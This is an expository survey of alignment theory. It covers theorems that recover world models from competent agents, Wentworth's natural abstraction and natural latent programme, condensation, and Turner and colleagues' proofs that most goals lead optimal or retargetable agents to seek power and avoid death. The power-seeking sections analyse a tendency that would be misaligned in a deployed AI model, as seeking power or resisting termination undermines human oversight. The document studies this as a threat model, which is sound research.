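The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P. A table of these *transition probabilities* for every s, a and s′ is a *world model*, because it is enough to simulate the environment. The agent always knows the current state and never chooses its actions at random.

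A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent counts as competent at depth n if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

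|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075. Even a poor agent reveals an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. With P still at 0.5, raising δ to 0.9 and n to 10,001 gives a bound of 0.022. The bound is weak for rare events, so an imperfect agent's model of them may be very inaccurate. If P is 0.001, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error may be as large as 0.0047, almost five times P.

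The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice between two predictions. Suppose a door opens 30% of the time when a robot pushes it, and closes again afterwards. The robot can satisfy its goal in either of two ways:

- raise its left arm, then push the door 100 times and have it open at most k times
- raise its right arm, then push the door 100 times and have it open more than k times

The robot can't control how often the door opens, so it only decides which arm to raise. If k is 29, it should raise its right arm, since the door opens more than 29 times with probability 54%. If k is 30, it should raise its left arm, since the door opens at most 30 times with probability 55%. We can estimate the probability that the door opens by increasing k until the robot switches arms. Richens and colleagues' formula gives (30 − 1/2)/100 = 0.295. An agent with δ above 0 may switch a little too early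 or too late, which makes the estimate less accurate. For each transition, the proof needs only n goals of this kind, so the agent doesn't have to be competent at every goal.

The theorem does not extend to agents that can pursue only goals about the next state. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal for every one of these goals without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. If all actions have the same effects, for instance, every action is optimal for every such goal, whatever those effects are.

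The umbrella agent, however, reveals the probability of rain in a single step, because it has to weigh the known cost of the umbrella against the risk of rain. A goal such as "be in one of these states next" only requires the agent to compare actions. In the longer goals, the number k takes the place of the cost. So whether an agent's choices reveal a model depends on both the kinds of goals it can pursue and how far ahead it looks.

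Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most 5 possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. The average error in the recovered transition probabilities fell with more training and with deeper goals:

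| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's standard of competence. The procedure still worked well when their average performance was good. These agents already had explicit models, which they had estimated from their training and used for planning. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent's choices, but it does not test whether agents without an explicit model acquire one. Going beyond depth 50 helped little, probably because most of the remaining error was in the agents' own models.

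### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the 2025 theorem to agents that act at random or cannot see the full state. For agents that act at random, the proof requires δ to be below 1/2. An agent with δ = 1/2 could raise either arm with equal probability for every k, so its choices would carry no information about the door.

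With hidden states, the theorem holds even for an agent that can't see anything. The goals still refer to the real states, and taking a long time carries no penalty. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it 100 times, so it only needs to know which arm to raise at the start. Cifuentes finds this counterintuitive, and notes that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes. If all states look the same, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. A penalty for slowness might also break the result.

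Cifuentes also found simpler goals that reveal a deterministic agent's model more precisely. Each goal lets the agent choose between r successes in a row and t failures in a row, which have probabilities P^r and (1 − P)^t. Varying r and t gives an estimate whose error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original theorem.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, required only good average performance instead of competence at every goal. The tasks are bets on what the agent will observe if it takes a certain sequence of actions. If one side of a bet wins 80% of the time, an agent that always picks that side wins 80% of its bets, and an agent that picks the other side a fraction w of the time wins 0.8 − 0.6w of them. Its loss relative to the best possible win rate is 0.75w, so an agent that keeps this loss to at most 3% picks the less likely side at most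 4% of the time. An agent with good average performance must therefore pick the likelier side in most bets where one side is clearly more likely to win.

This also limits what the agent can forget. If two histories leave the agent with the same memory but the better bet after one is the opposite of the better bet after the other, it must bet badly after at least one of them. The agent can still bet well without distinguishing a 70% chance from an 80% chance, since the same side is better in both cases. To recover the probabilities, Nayebi lets the agent choose between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance, much as we varied the cost of the umbrella.

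The 2025 theorem shows that a competent agent's policy contains the information in a world model. As Richens and colleagues make clear, it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, and it also doesn't show that the agent needs a separate model. Other researchers have still cited the theorem as a reason to build explicit world models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) says it establishes that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents, and trains a language model to simulate the environments in which agents work.

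### The same model, different summaries

Nayebi also proved that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same family of bets, their memories divide the tested histories into the same groups, provided neither memory makes any distinction that the clear bets do not require. The memories then differ only in how they label the groups.

This result is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it applies only if both agents face the same tests and have enough memory for every distinction the tests require. For example, both agents will separate wet days from dry ones if the tests are only about rain, or hot days from cold ones if the tests are only about temperature.

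The theorems that recover a world model are further from the hypothesis, because they take the states of the environment as given and recover only the probabilities of moving between them. Two agents could predict exactly how a forest changes from one detailed state to the next without either needing a concept that groups all the states in which a certain tree is standing. The error bound is also weak for rare events, so imperfect agents may leave different transitions out of their models. Even two agents with the same complete model may summarise it differently when they have only a few signals, as the coat agent and the umbrella agent do.

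## 2020–2025: The environment as the source of abstractions

Wentworth's own argument for convergence starts with the environment instead of the agents. In a world like ours, most details about a thing have no predictable effects far away, so few goals give an agent a reason to keep them. The details that do have such effects tend to leave traces in many places, where many agents can learn them.

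### What survives at a distance

Wentworth set out the argument from distance in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is a single "yes" or "no", and each player mishears it 10% of the time. The probability that it is still right after n whispers is

1/2 + 1/2 · 0.8ⁿ

The last player's chance of being right is 90% after one whisper, 55% after ten and 51% after twenty, which is barely better than guessing. But if every player whispers in the language they heard, the last player still knows which language the first one used.

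In any long chain of messages, the mutual information between the original message and the latest one can't rise, because passing a message on adds no information about the original, and it can't fall below zero. It therefore approaches a limit, and the loss at each step approaches zero. Any information that lasts must pass through the later steps almost perfectly. The theorem also shows that only a *deterministic constraint* can carry information with no loss at all, meaning that some quantity computed from one message, such as its language, always equals a quantity computed from the next.

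In physics, the players are the layers of matter between a thing and a distant observer. A toaster warms the air next to it, which warms the air next to that. Influences travel only through what lies in between, so every long-range effect passes through many layers. Time works the same way, with each moment as a layer.

Take a sealed, insulated box that holds one mole of helium. An exact description needs three numbers for the position of each atom and three for its velocity, about 3.6 × 10²⁴ in all. Nearly all of this information soon becomes useless. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth estimated that each collision between billiard balls roughly doubles any uncertainty about their motion. At that rate, an error of one nanometre grows to a metre in 30 collisions, and an atom in a gas at ordinary pressure collides billions of times a second. But the collisions never change the number of atoms,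 the volume of the box or the total energy. Suppose the energy E is 3,740 joules and the volume V is 25 litres. For n = 1 mole of helium, with the gas constant R = 8.314, the temperature is

T = 2E / (3nR) = 300 kelvin

and the gas law PV = nRT gives a pressure P of about 100,000 pascals, close to that of the atmosphere. An engineer who wants to know whether the lid will hold needs only these few numbers. So does someone who wants to use the box to warm a room.

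Physicists know which quantities last in a gas, but in other systems the number of lasting quantities is an empirical question. Comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth's 2021 plan for this research, describe an early simulation of a random network of variables. Three to ten dimensions were enough to describe the statistical connection between two distant regions of 110 variables each. Wentworth's Topos Institute slides, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, give an even more lopsided example, in which the strongest component of the covariance has size 598,000, the next 121, and the third 0.19. These examples support the claim that short summaries exist, but they can't show that the summaries match human concepts, because people have no concepts for parts of a random network.

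### What many places record

The argument from redundancy concerns how agents learn. Any small patch of a bicycle's frame shows the colour of the bicycle, and any small patch of a spinning gear shows how fast the gear turns. A learner can pick up such facts from many places and apply them in many others. The exact motion of one atom in the gear appears in only one place, so a learner that misses it there cannot learn it elsewhere.

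Redundancy can also preserve information when no single copy is reliable. In an example from *The Telephone Theorem*, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece, then two to match each of those, and so on, discarding the old pieces each time. Suppose each cut adds an independent random error of about 1 mm. After 16 rounds there are 65,536 strings, and a typical string is off by about 4 mm because it has accumulated the errors of 16 cuts. The average length of all the strings is off by only about 1 mm and hardly changes in later rounds.

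Whether information is redundant depends on what else the world contains. Wentworth imagines that only one tree survives the destruction of the Earth. Most of its DNA sequence would then predict nothing about anything far away. In a world with many related trees, the sequence they share is a good candidate for a natural abstraction, even though it is too long for anyone to hold in mind.

### From information to goals

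One reader of the 2021 plan linked it to instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as money or energy, and suggested that most utility functions depend on the same aspects of most systems. Wentworth agreed, reasoning that if natural abstractions are the information relevant to many things in many places, they are also likely to matter to whatever a particular agent cares about. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth argued that most of a large world is far away, so most utility functions mostly concern distant things, and averaging over many of them picks out the information that is relevant far away.

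The four-step game gives some support to this claim about preferences. Suppose an agent's goal is to guess where one helium atom will be an hour from now. No feasible record of the atoms' present positions helps, so all such records have the same value. The agent can still have this goal, but it no longer has a reason to prefer one encoder over another. Chaos can therefore remove many of the odd preferences that prevent agreement in the bare game.

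The averaging argument doesn't cover every goal. An agent that cares about the next collision of a nearby atom has a use for that atom's position. Wentworth replies that we are mostly not interested in agents that optimise only a tiny cube of space around themselves. That may be reasonable, but it means the argument depends on restricting which goals count.

The reader who saw the link to instrumental convergence also raised a harder problem. The best way to compress a file with loss depends on the agent's goals, unlike the best way to compress it without loss. If even the short summary of a system is too long for an agent, what it drops may depend on its values. Wentworth accepts that values influence which abstractions an agent uses. For example, an alien with no interest in the Earth's surface would have no concept of a tree. But he thinks agents with different values still draw their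 abstractions from the same roughly discrete set, which the environment supplies. An agent either has the concept of a tree or lacks it, with no smooth range of slightly different tree concepts in between.

Wentworth's analogy for this is a set of points that form six clumps. One algorithm may find all six and another may merge them into two or three larger groups, but no reasonable algorithm splits a clump through the middle. The analogy fits trees if the things in a forest form clumps. It fits temperature or the chance of rain less well, because their values have no gaps between groups.

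### Useful, indispensable or convergent

People have used "natural" in at least three ways in this debate. A natural abstraction can be one that would be *useful* to many agents if they had it, one that is *indispensable* for some tasks, or one that agents *converge* on when local selection shapes them. Local selection makes small changes to a system and keeps those that work better, as in natural selection or the gradual adjustment of a neural network's weights during training.

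The number zero shows the difference between usefulness and convergence. It is useful to anyone who calculates, but some ancient cultures had no concept of it, as one reader of the 2021 plan remarked. A local search may miss a useful structure because it is too many steps away. Many selected systems could also settle on the same solution to a task that has other solutions, so an abstraction need not be indispensable for systems to converge on it.

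Wentworth holds the convergence reading. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth made the claim about minds under selection pressure and said that optimal behaviour alone did not establish it, since an agent that encrypts its inputs can behave optimally. Wentworth expects the extra structure to arise because selection tends to find solutions that still work when their parameters shift slightly, and strategies that still work when the data change slightly. The preference model is closer to the usefulness reading, because it measures how many goals favour an information structure and ignores how agents come to have that structure. A result in that model could show that many agents would benefit from an abstraction without showing that training would produce it.

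### Natural latents

The most precise version of Wentworth's programme concerns *latent variables*, quantities that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. The bias of a coin is one example. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable Λ *natural* over two observed things X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once we know Λ, X₁ and X₂ carry no further information about each other. In symbols, P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ).
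- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Suppose two towns in the same valley are always either both hot or both cold, and each has a market that is busy or quiet for purely local reasons. If we describe each town by its temperature and the state of its market, the shared temperature is a natural latent, because we can read it off in either town, and once we know it, nothing more about one town helps us predict the other. Temperature plays a similar role for distant parts of a gas in equilibrium, though only approximately.

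The central theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. A mediating latent contains all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and a redundant latent is part of that shared information. A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so it is the smallest mediating latent (every other one contains it) and the largest redundant one.

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who may think about the world in very different terms. The result rests on three assumptions:

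1. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
2. They divide what they observe into the same X₁ and X₂.
3. Each agent's latent satisfies mediation, so it fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂.

Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" part follows from the central theorem. For the "only if" part, Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. He could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

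The guarantee fails if the towns' temperatures agree only 90% of the time. Alice might explain the connection by the first town's temperature, and Bob by the second's. Both explanations satisfy mediation and make the same predictions, but the two latents differ one day in ten. Neither agent has made a mistake, because no fact can be inferred with certainty from each town's temperature separately.

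The theorem also covers approximate cases, with errors measured in bits. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first. The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly, so by the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most twice that uncertainty, or about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

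Suppose Λ is an exact natural latent over X₁ and X₂, and an agent observes X₁ but has goals only about X₂. Two observations give the same posterior for X₂ exactly when they give the same value of Λ. By Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem, Λ is the smallest signal that is best for every one of these goals. So agents with different goals about X₂ have a reason to keep the same information, provided that a natural latent exists and they have enough signals to record it.

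They don't have to keep *only* that information. In the valley, Bob's latent could also include the state of both markets. Wentworth and Lorell rely on intuition to get from translation to convergence, and they present it as a suggestion without proving it. They expect systems with limited bandwidth to use the smallest mediating latent, and systems that must cope with losing individual inputs to track redundant information.

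### Gaps and repairs

Critics set out the main weaknesses of the programme in 2023, before the work on natural latents. One was that its theorems described infinite limits, while useful abstractions belong to intermediate distances. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing next to the machine, but not to someone in another galaxy. The early definition of redundancy had the same problem. It counted information as redundant if it survived repeatedly deleting one variable and redrawing it at random based on the others. If a written record of a coin flip is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw adds another 10% chance of error, and after twenty redraws almost no information about the original flip remains.

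Natural latents largely fix this problem. Their error bounds apply at any finite distance, and Wentworth and Lorell describe the handling of approximation as a major piece that had been missing. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* replaces the endless redrawing with a single step that redraws all the variables at once, each conditional on the others. The result is an approximate natural latent that is competitive with other such latents.

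The critics also objected that the definitions depend on how we divide the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always either both on the left of a line or both on the right. If the variables are their positions, each one reveals the side, so the side is redundant information. Physicists could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Then only the centre of mass reveals the side, and the redundancy is gone, although nothing physical has changed. Wentworth appeals to locality, arguing that variables describing separate places have a special status because things interact directly only with what is near them in space and time. This is plausible for towns and gears. But a centre of mass is also an ordinary thing to think about, and the 2025 theorem doesn't settle the matter, since it assumes that the agents already agree on X₁ and X₂. Posts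 such as *Abstractions are not Natural* pursue the separate dispute over whether any choice of variables is independent of the observer.

A third problem, still open, is that information theory does not account for how hard information is to extract. Some scrambling functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so a scrambled message can contain all the information in the original and still be useless to a reader. Wentworth accepted this criticism. The 2025 theorem guarantees that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but not that anyone can find or compute it. This is a serious limitation for researchers who hope to locate human concepts inside a neural network.

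The theorems also leave the most important empirical claims unproved. One reader of *The Telephone Theorem* found its mathematics close to a tautology. The theorem lets an agent replace the latest message with a posterior over the original one, and it shows that these posteriors eventually stop changing. It doesn't give a general way to find the simple quantities people use, such as pressure or volume, or prove that simple ones exist. Natural latents don't always exist either. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ become independent once we know the value of some quantity that each of them determines. Experiments would have to show how often the real world comes close to this, and in 2023 the critics complained that there had been few. The programme is small, with an estimated one to ten full-time researchers according to *Natural abstractions*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of alignment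 research.

The theory may not cover some concepts. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth said that mathematical concepts such as groups and fields are very natural, but that the probabilistic framework does not handle them at all.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* has similar aims but starts from how an agent stores information for later use. As Abram Demski explains in *Condensation* (2025), Claude Shannon's information theory deals with how to encode information when all of it has to be encoded, while condensation also deals with how the information is organised. In *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski describes the aim as *local relevance*, meaning that an agent can answer typical questions by looking up small parts of what it has stored.

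An agent can record the four kinds of weather in two bits, using one for temperature and the other for either rain or which of the two crosswise groups the day belongs to. Both codes are equally short and lose no information. But to find out whether it is raining, the agent has to read one bit with the first code and both with the second. If half of the questions are about temperature and half about rain, the agent reads an average of 1 bit per question with the first code and 1.5 with the second. If the agent often had to answer the odd goal's question instead of the one about rain, the second code would be better. Natural latents depend only on the probabilities of the observations, and because the four kinds of weather are equally likely, those probabilities give no reason to prefer either code. Condensation can favor one because it also takes the questions into account, which brings it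 closer to a theory of goals.

### One temperature, many thresholds

Wentworth's programme describes natural abstractions as quantities that survive at a distance, appear in many places and explain why those places are connected. The preference model defines an abstraction's naturalness by how many goals favour it. The two accounts fit together well when an agent can record the whole of a natural latent.

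Natural latents and retargetability become separate questions when a summary is too small to hold the whole latent. Temperature is about as good a natural latent as the physical world offers, but an agent with only two signals has to choose a cutoff. Every cutoff is a function of temperature, and the mediation and redundancy conditions don't rank them. To call one cutoff more natural than another, we would have to compare for how many goals each is the better choice.

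## 2021–2022: Retargetable decision-makers

There are infinitely many possible goals, so a claim about most of them needs a rule for counting. One such rule came from research on whether capable AI systems would tend to seek power. Some researchers expected this because power helps with almost any goal, while others thought the worry projected human instincts onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published at NeurIPS in 2021) developed a mathematical version of the first view. Its rule compares each goal only with rearranged versions of itself.

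### Six versions of one goal

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, reduce the game to a single choice. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. The agent ignores the game's usual score. Its goal gives one of the three outcomes utility 10, another 5 and the last 0, and there are six ways to do this:

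| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | die |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | die |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | survive |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | survive |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | survive |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | survive |

Surviving is best for four of the six goals, because two of the three outcomes require it. The six goals form an *orbit*, the set of all goals we can get from one goal by reassigning its utilities among the outcomes. Any three different utilities give the same four-to-two split. If two utilities are equal, the orbit is smaller. For example, utilities of 10, 0 and 0 give only three goals, and surviving is best for two of them.

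In Turner and colleagues' definition, most goals favour option B over option A if, in every orbit, at least as many goals favour B as favour A. Goals that rank the two equally count for neither side. The definition doesn't weigh one orbit against another, so it doesn't need a probability distribution over the infinite set of goals. But it counts every goal within an orbit equally, however unlikely any agent is to have it.

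The 2021 theorems apply this definition to environments with finitely many states. A goal gives each state a reward, and the agent follows an optimal policy. Suppose the agent is at a fork, and the paths on the right include a copy of the paths on the left, meaning that exchanging some of the states turns every path on the left into a path on the right. If a goal makes going left strictly best, exchanging the rewards of those states in the same way gives a goal that makes going right strictly best. Each goal that favors left therefore has its own matching goal that favors right. The reverse need not hold, since the right may also have a path with no counterpart on the left.

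In the full game of Pac-Man, death leads to a single "game over" state, while a living player can reach thousands of other states or cycles of states and stay there. So for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, most goals favour avoiding the ghost, even though few of these goals resemble the game's score.

Turner and colleagues measured the *power* of a state by how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across a range of goals. An action that leads to more power is not always optimal for more goals. In one small environment, with rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 but is optimal with probability 1/3. Another leads to a state with power 2/3 but is optimal with probability 2/3.

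### Replacing optimality with retargetability

Real agents are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli showed that the argument doesn't need them to be, since it depends only on how an agent's choice changes when its goal changes. Consider six agents that face the Pac-Man choice:

- a maximiser, which picks the outcome with the highest utility
- a minimiser, which picks the outcome with the lowest utility
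- a noisy maximiser, which picks each outcome with a probability proportional to e (about 2.72) raised to the power of its utility
- a satisficer, which picks at random among the outcomes with a utility of at least 3
- a random agent, which gives each outcome a probability of 1/3
- a stubborn agent, which always dies

We can count for how many of the six goals each agent is more likely to survive, equally likely to survive or die, or more likely to die:

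| Agent | More likely to survive | Equally likely | More likely to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Minimiser | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Noisy maximiser | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficer | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Stubborn | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Even an agent that tries to do as badly as possible usually survives, because the worst outcome is usually one of the fruits. Only the stubborn agent tends to die. Its choice doesn't depend on its goal, so changing the goal can't make it survive.

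To state this generally, let θ be the setting that steers a decision procedure. It may be a utility function, but it can be anything whose parts we can exchange. Let f(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure chooses an outcome in the set A when its setting is θ. The procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if there is one fixed relabelling σ that reverses every preference for A:

if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | σθ) < f(B | σθ).

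For the maximiser, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry is such a relabelling, because whenever death had the highest utility, the cherry now has it. The same swap doesn't turn every goal that favours surviving into one that favours dying. If the apple has the highest utility, it still does after the swap, so the agent still survives. No other relabelling works either, because four goals favour surviving, only two favour dying, and a relabelling never turns two different goals into the same one.

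A procedure is *n-fold retargetable* from A to B if, for every orbit, we can choose n relabellings σ₁, …, σₙ that meet three conditions:

1. Each one turns every setting in the orbit that favours A into a setting that favours B.
2. The new settings are all allowed.
3. Two different relabellings never produce the same new setting, even when they start from different settings that favour A.

Theorem 3.6 of the 2022 paper shows that if a procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings make it favour B as make it favour A.

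Suppose k settings in an orbit favour A. The relabelling σ₁ turns them into k settings that favour B, which are all different because a relabelling can be undone. The relabelling σ₂ also gives k settings that favour B, and by the third condition none of them is among the k from σ₁. Together, the n relabellings give nk different settings that favour B, so the orbit contains at least that many.

In the Pac-Man table, k is 2. Swapping death with the cherry turns the first two rows into the third and fifth, and swapping death with the apple turns them into the sixth and fourth. The maximiser is therefore twofold retargetable from dying to surviving, so at least twice as many goals favour surviving as dying. In general, B does at least as well as A in at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit.

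The third condition rules out counting the same setting twice. In an example adapted from Turner and Tadepalli to the Pac-Man utilities, an agent dies when its utilities for death, the cherry and the apple are (10, 5, 0), (5, 0, 10) or (0, 10, 5), and survives otherwise. Either exchange turns each of these three goals into one for which the agent survives. But both exchanges produce the same three goals, so the agent survives for only half of the orbit.

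### More options are not always enough

The theorem can often be summarised as saying that agents tend to choose the larger set of options, but this summary can fail when the options are gambles. Suppose a surviving Pac-Man must choose between two gambles, one with a 70% chance of the cherry and a 30% chance of the apple, and the other with these chances reversed. There are still two ways to survive and one way to die.

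Now let the utilities be 10, 9 and 0. If death has utility 10, the better gamble is worth 0.7 · 9 = 6.3, so dying is best. If death has utility 9, the better gamble is worth 0.7 · 10 = 7, and dying is still best. Surviving is best only if death has utility 0. Dying is therefore best for four of the six goals, although it offers fewer options.

The argument fails because swapping death and the cherry turns certain death into a certain cherry, and that option is no longer available. Turner and Tadepalli's general result therefore requires B to contain n *copies* of A. There must be n swaps, each of which turns the options in A into options in B without disturbing the other copies or changing the full set of options. The tendency then applies to every procedure whose choices depend only on the options' expected utilities, which includes every agent in the table except the stubborn one.

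### The Montezuma's Revenge argument

Turner and Tadepalli then applied their definitions to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. The player has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. If an agent picks its first action by comparing the rewards for these actions, we can swap the reward for "down" with the reward for any of the other four. This makes the agent fourfold retargetable away from "down", so at least four times as many goals lead it to choose some other first action as lead it to choose "down".

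This tendency depends on what the goals reward. Suppose the player dies unless the first action is "down". If goals reward first actions, most still favour a different action. But if goals reward outcomes later in the game, most favour going down, since a living player can reach many more outcomes. The theorem applies to both cases, but the orbits contain different goals.

The main example concerns whether the agent leaves the first room. A goal assigns a reward to each screen the player might see after 1,000 steps. Far more of these screens require leaving the room than staying in it, because other rooms can appear with many different scores and sets of items. Let n be the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that require staying, rounded down. An agent that always reaches the screen with the highest reward leaves the room for at least n times as many goals as it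 stays for.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behaviour according to the rewards it receives, may not be able to reach that screen. For these agents, Turner and Tadepalli considered goals that give a fixed reward for each item the player ends up with. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too little to leave the first room, whatever the items are worth. Rewards outside the room can't affect what it learns, so swapping the items' rewards won't make it leave.

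Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, where there is a sword, and every item has a different positive value. If the trained agent stays in the first room, the key there must be worth more to it than the sword, so swapping the two values makes it leave to get the sword. A perfect planner would leave in either case, because it could collect both items. Go-Explore, which records the places it has reached and how to return to them, can explore much more of the game, so Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be even more retargetable.

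"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" proves its results about perfect maximisers, but compares learning algorithms only through an informal argument about how well each one explores. It trains no agents to test its claims. It presents the broader claim, that more impressive algorithms will tend to be more retargetable, as speculation.

The claim is plausible for algorithms valued for their ability to learn many tasks, but weaker for systems that are very good at one task. A commenter on a post by Wentworth gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines a search through possible moves with specialised rules for judging whether a position is winning. If its goal were changed to maximising the largest number of pawns it ever has, those rules would be of little use, and its tables of solved endgames would have to be recomputed.

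### Retargeting the search

The post that prompted this comment, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), contains a proposal with a confusingly similar name, which Wentworth called "Just Retarget the Search". The proposal assumes that a trained AI system contains a general-purpose search process, which can look for ways to achieve whatever goal it is given. It also assumes that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, so that the system has an internal concept of what its makers want it to aim for, such as the user's intentions. Researchers would find the concept and the search process, then rewire the search to pursue the concept.

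Wentworth acknowledged that both assumptions could fail. A commenter doubted that trained systems would contain this kind of search, because searching is slower than using shortcuts suited to a particular goal. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit is a useful guide wherever the exit is. Wentworth also pointed out that people can switch between very different tasks at work, from finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice to shipping books abroad by Christmas.

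Retargeting the search is an intervention on a single system, whereas Turner and Tadepalli use hypothetical relabellings only to compare what a decision procedure would do under different goals. In their main examples, the goal is a reward function used to train the agent, which need not contain a search that anyone could redirect.

The two ideas also differ in how they relate to the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth's proposal needs the concept to exist already, so it can't be evidence that agents with different goals will share it. Retargetability assumes nothing about an agent's concepts, so researchers can use it to study whether many goals favour the same ones.

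### A preference that runs in a circle

For that purpose, "most goals favour B over A" should be transitive, as a preference would be. If most goals favour C over B, and most favour B over A, we would expect most to favour C over A. While trying to apply the 2022 results to abstractions, paulom found that this can fail.

Suppose there are three options, and an orbit contains three goals that score them as follows:

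| | Goal a | Goal b | Goal c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Option 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Option 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Option 1 beats option 2 under goals b and c, option 2 beats option 3 under goals a and c, and option 3 beats option 1 under goals a and b. The preferences therefore form a circle. Elections can produce the same kind of circle, known as the Condorcet paradox.

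Theorem 3.6 still holds here. Only goal a favours option 2 over option 1. One relabelling turns goal a into goal b and another turns it into goal c, so the choice is twofold retargetable from option 2 to option 1. The same is true of the other two pairs, but the three pairwise results don't produce a consistent ranking of the options.

Turner and colleagues had already noted that their inequalities hold only for each pair of options separately, because the goals that favour B over A may not be the ones that favour C over B. Turner and Tadepalli proved a limited form of consistency. If most goals favour B over A, the result still holds when we replace B with an option that scores at least as high under every goal, or A with one that scores no higher under any goal. Most goals can still favour B over A, C over B and A over C, because no option in such a circle scores at least as high under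 every goal as the one it is favoured over.

The repair that paulom proposed is to add up each option's scores over the orbit instead of counting wins. B then ranks at least as high as A if, for every orbit,

Σ f(B | θ) ≥ Σ f(A | θ)

where the sum runs over all settings θ in the orbit. Sums are ordinary numbers, so they can't form a circle. In the example all three sums are 6, and the options tie. Some options may remain unranked, because one can have the higher sum in one orbit and the lower sum in another.

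With sums, the size of each preference matters as well as its direction, so retargetability needs a stricter definition. If A beats B by some margin under a setting, then B must beat A by at least that margin after the relabelling. The proof again pairs each setting that favours A with its own partner, which now favours B by at least as much. Any settings left over are ties or favour B, so B's sum can't be lower. The circular example fails this stricter test because option 2 beats option 1 by 2 under goal a, while option 1 wins by only 1 under each of the other goals.

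Counting and summing agree when the only scores are 1 and 0, as when an option scores 1 if it is optimal and 0 otherwise. The number of wins minus the number of losses then equals the difference between the two options' sums. In Pac-Man, surviving has a sum of 4 and dying a sum of 2. Because each comparison depends only on these sums, comparisons of which option is optimal are never cyclic within a single goal's orbit.

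The value of an information structure can be 1/2 or 3/4 as well as 0 or 1, so it is not a score of this kind. Counting how many goals prefer one summary to another can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even when every relabelled goal is equally likely. *Natural Abstraction* therefore compares information structures by summing their values over orbits.

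## October 2023: Many goals in one world

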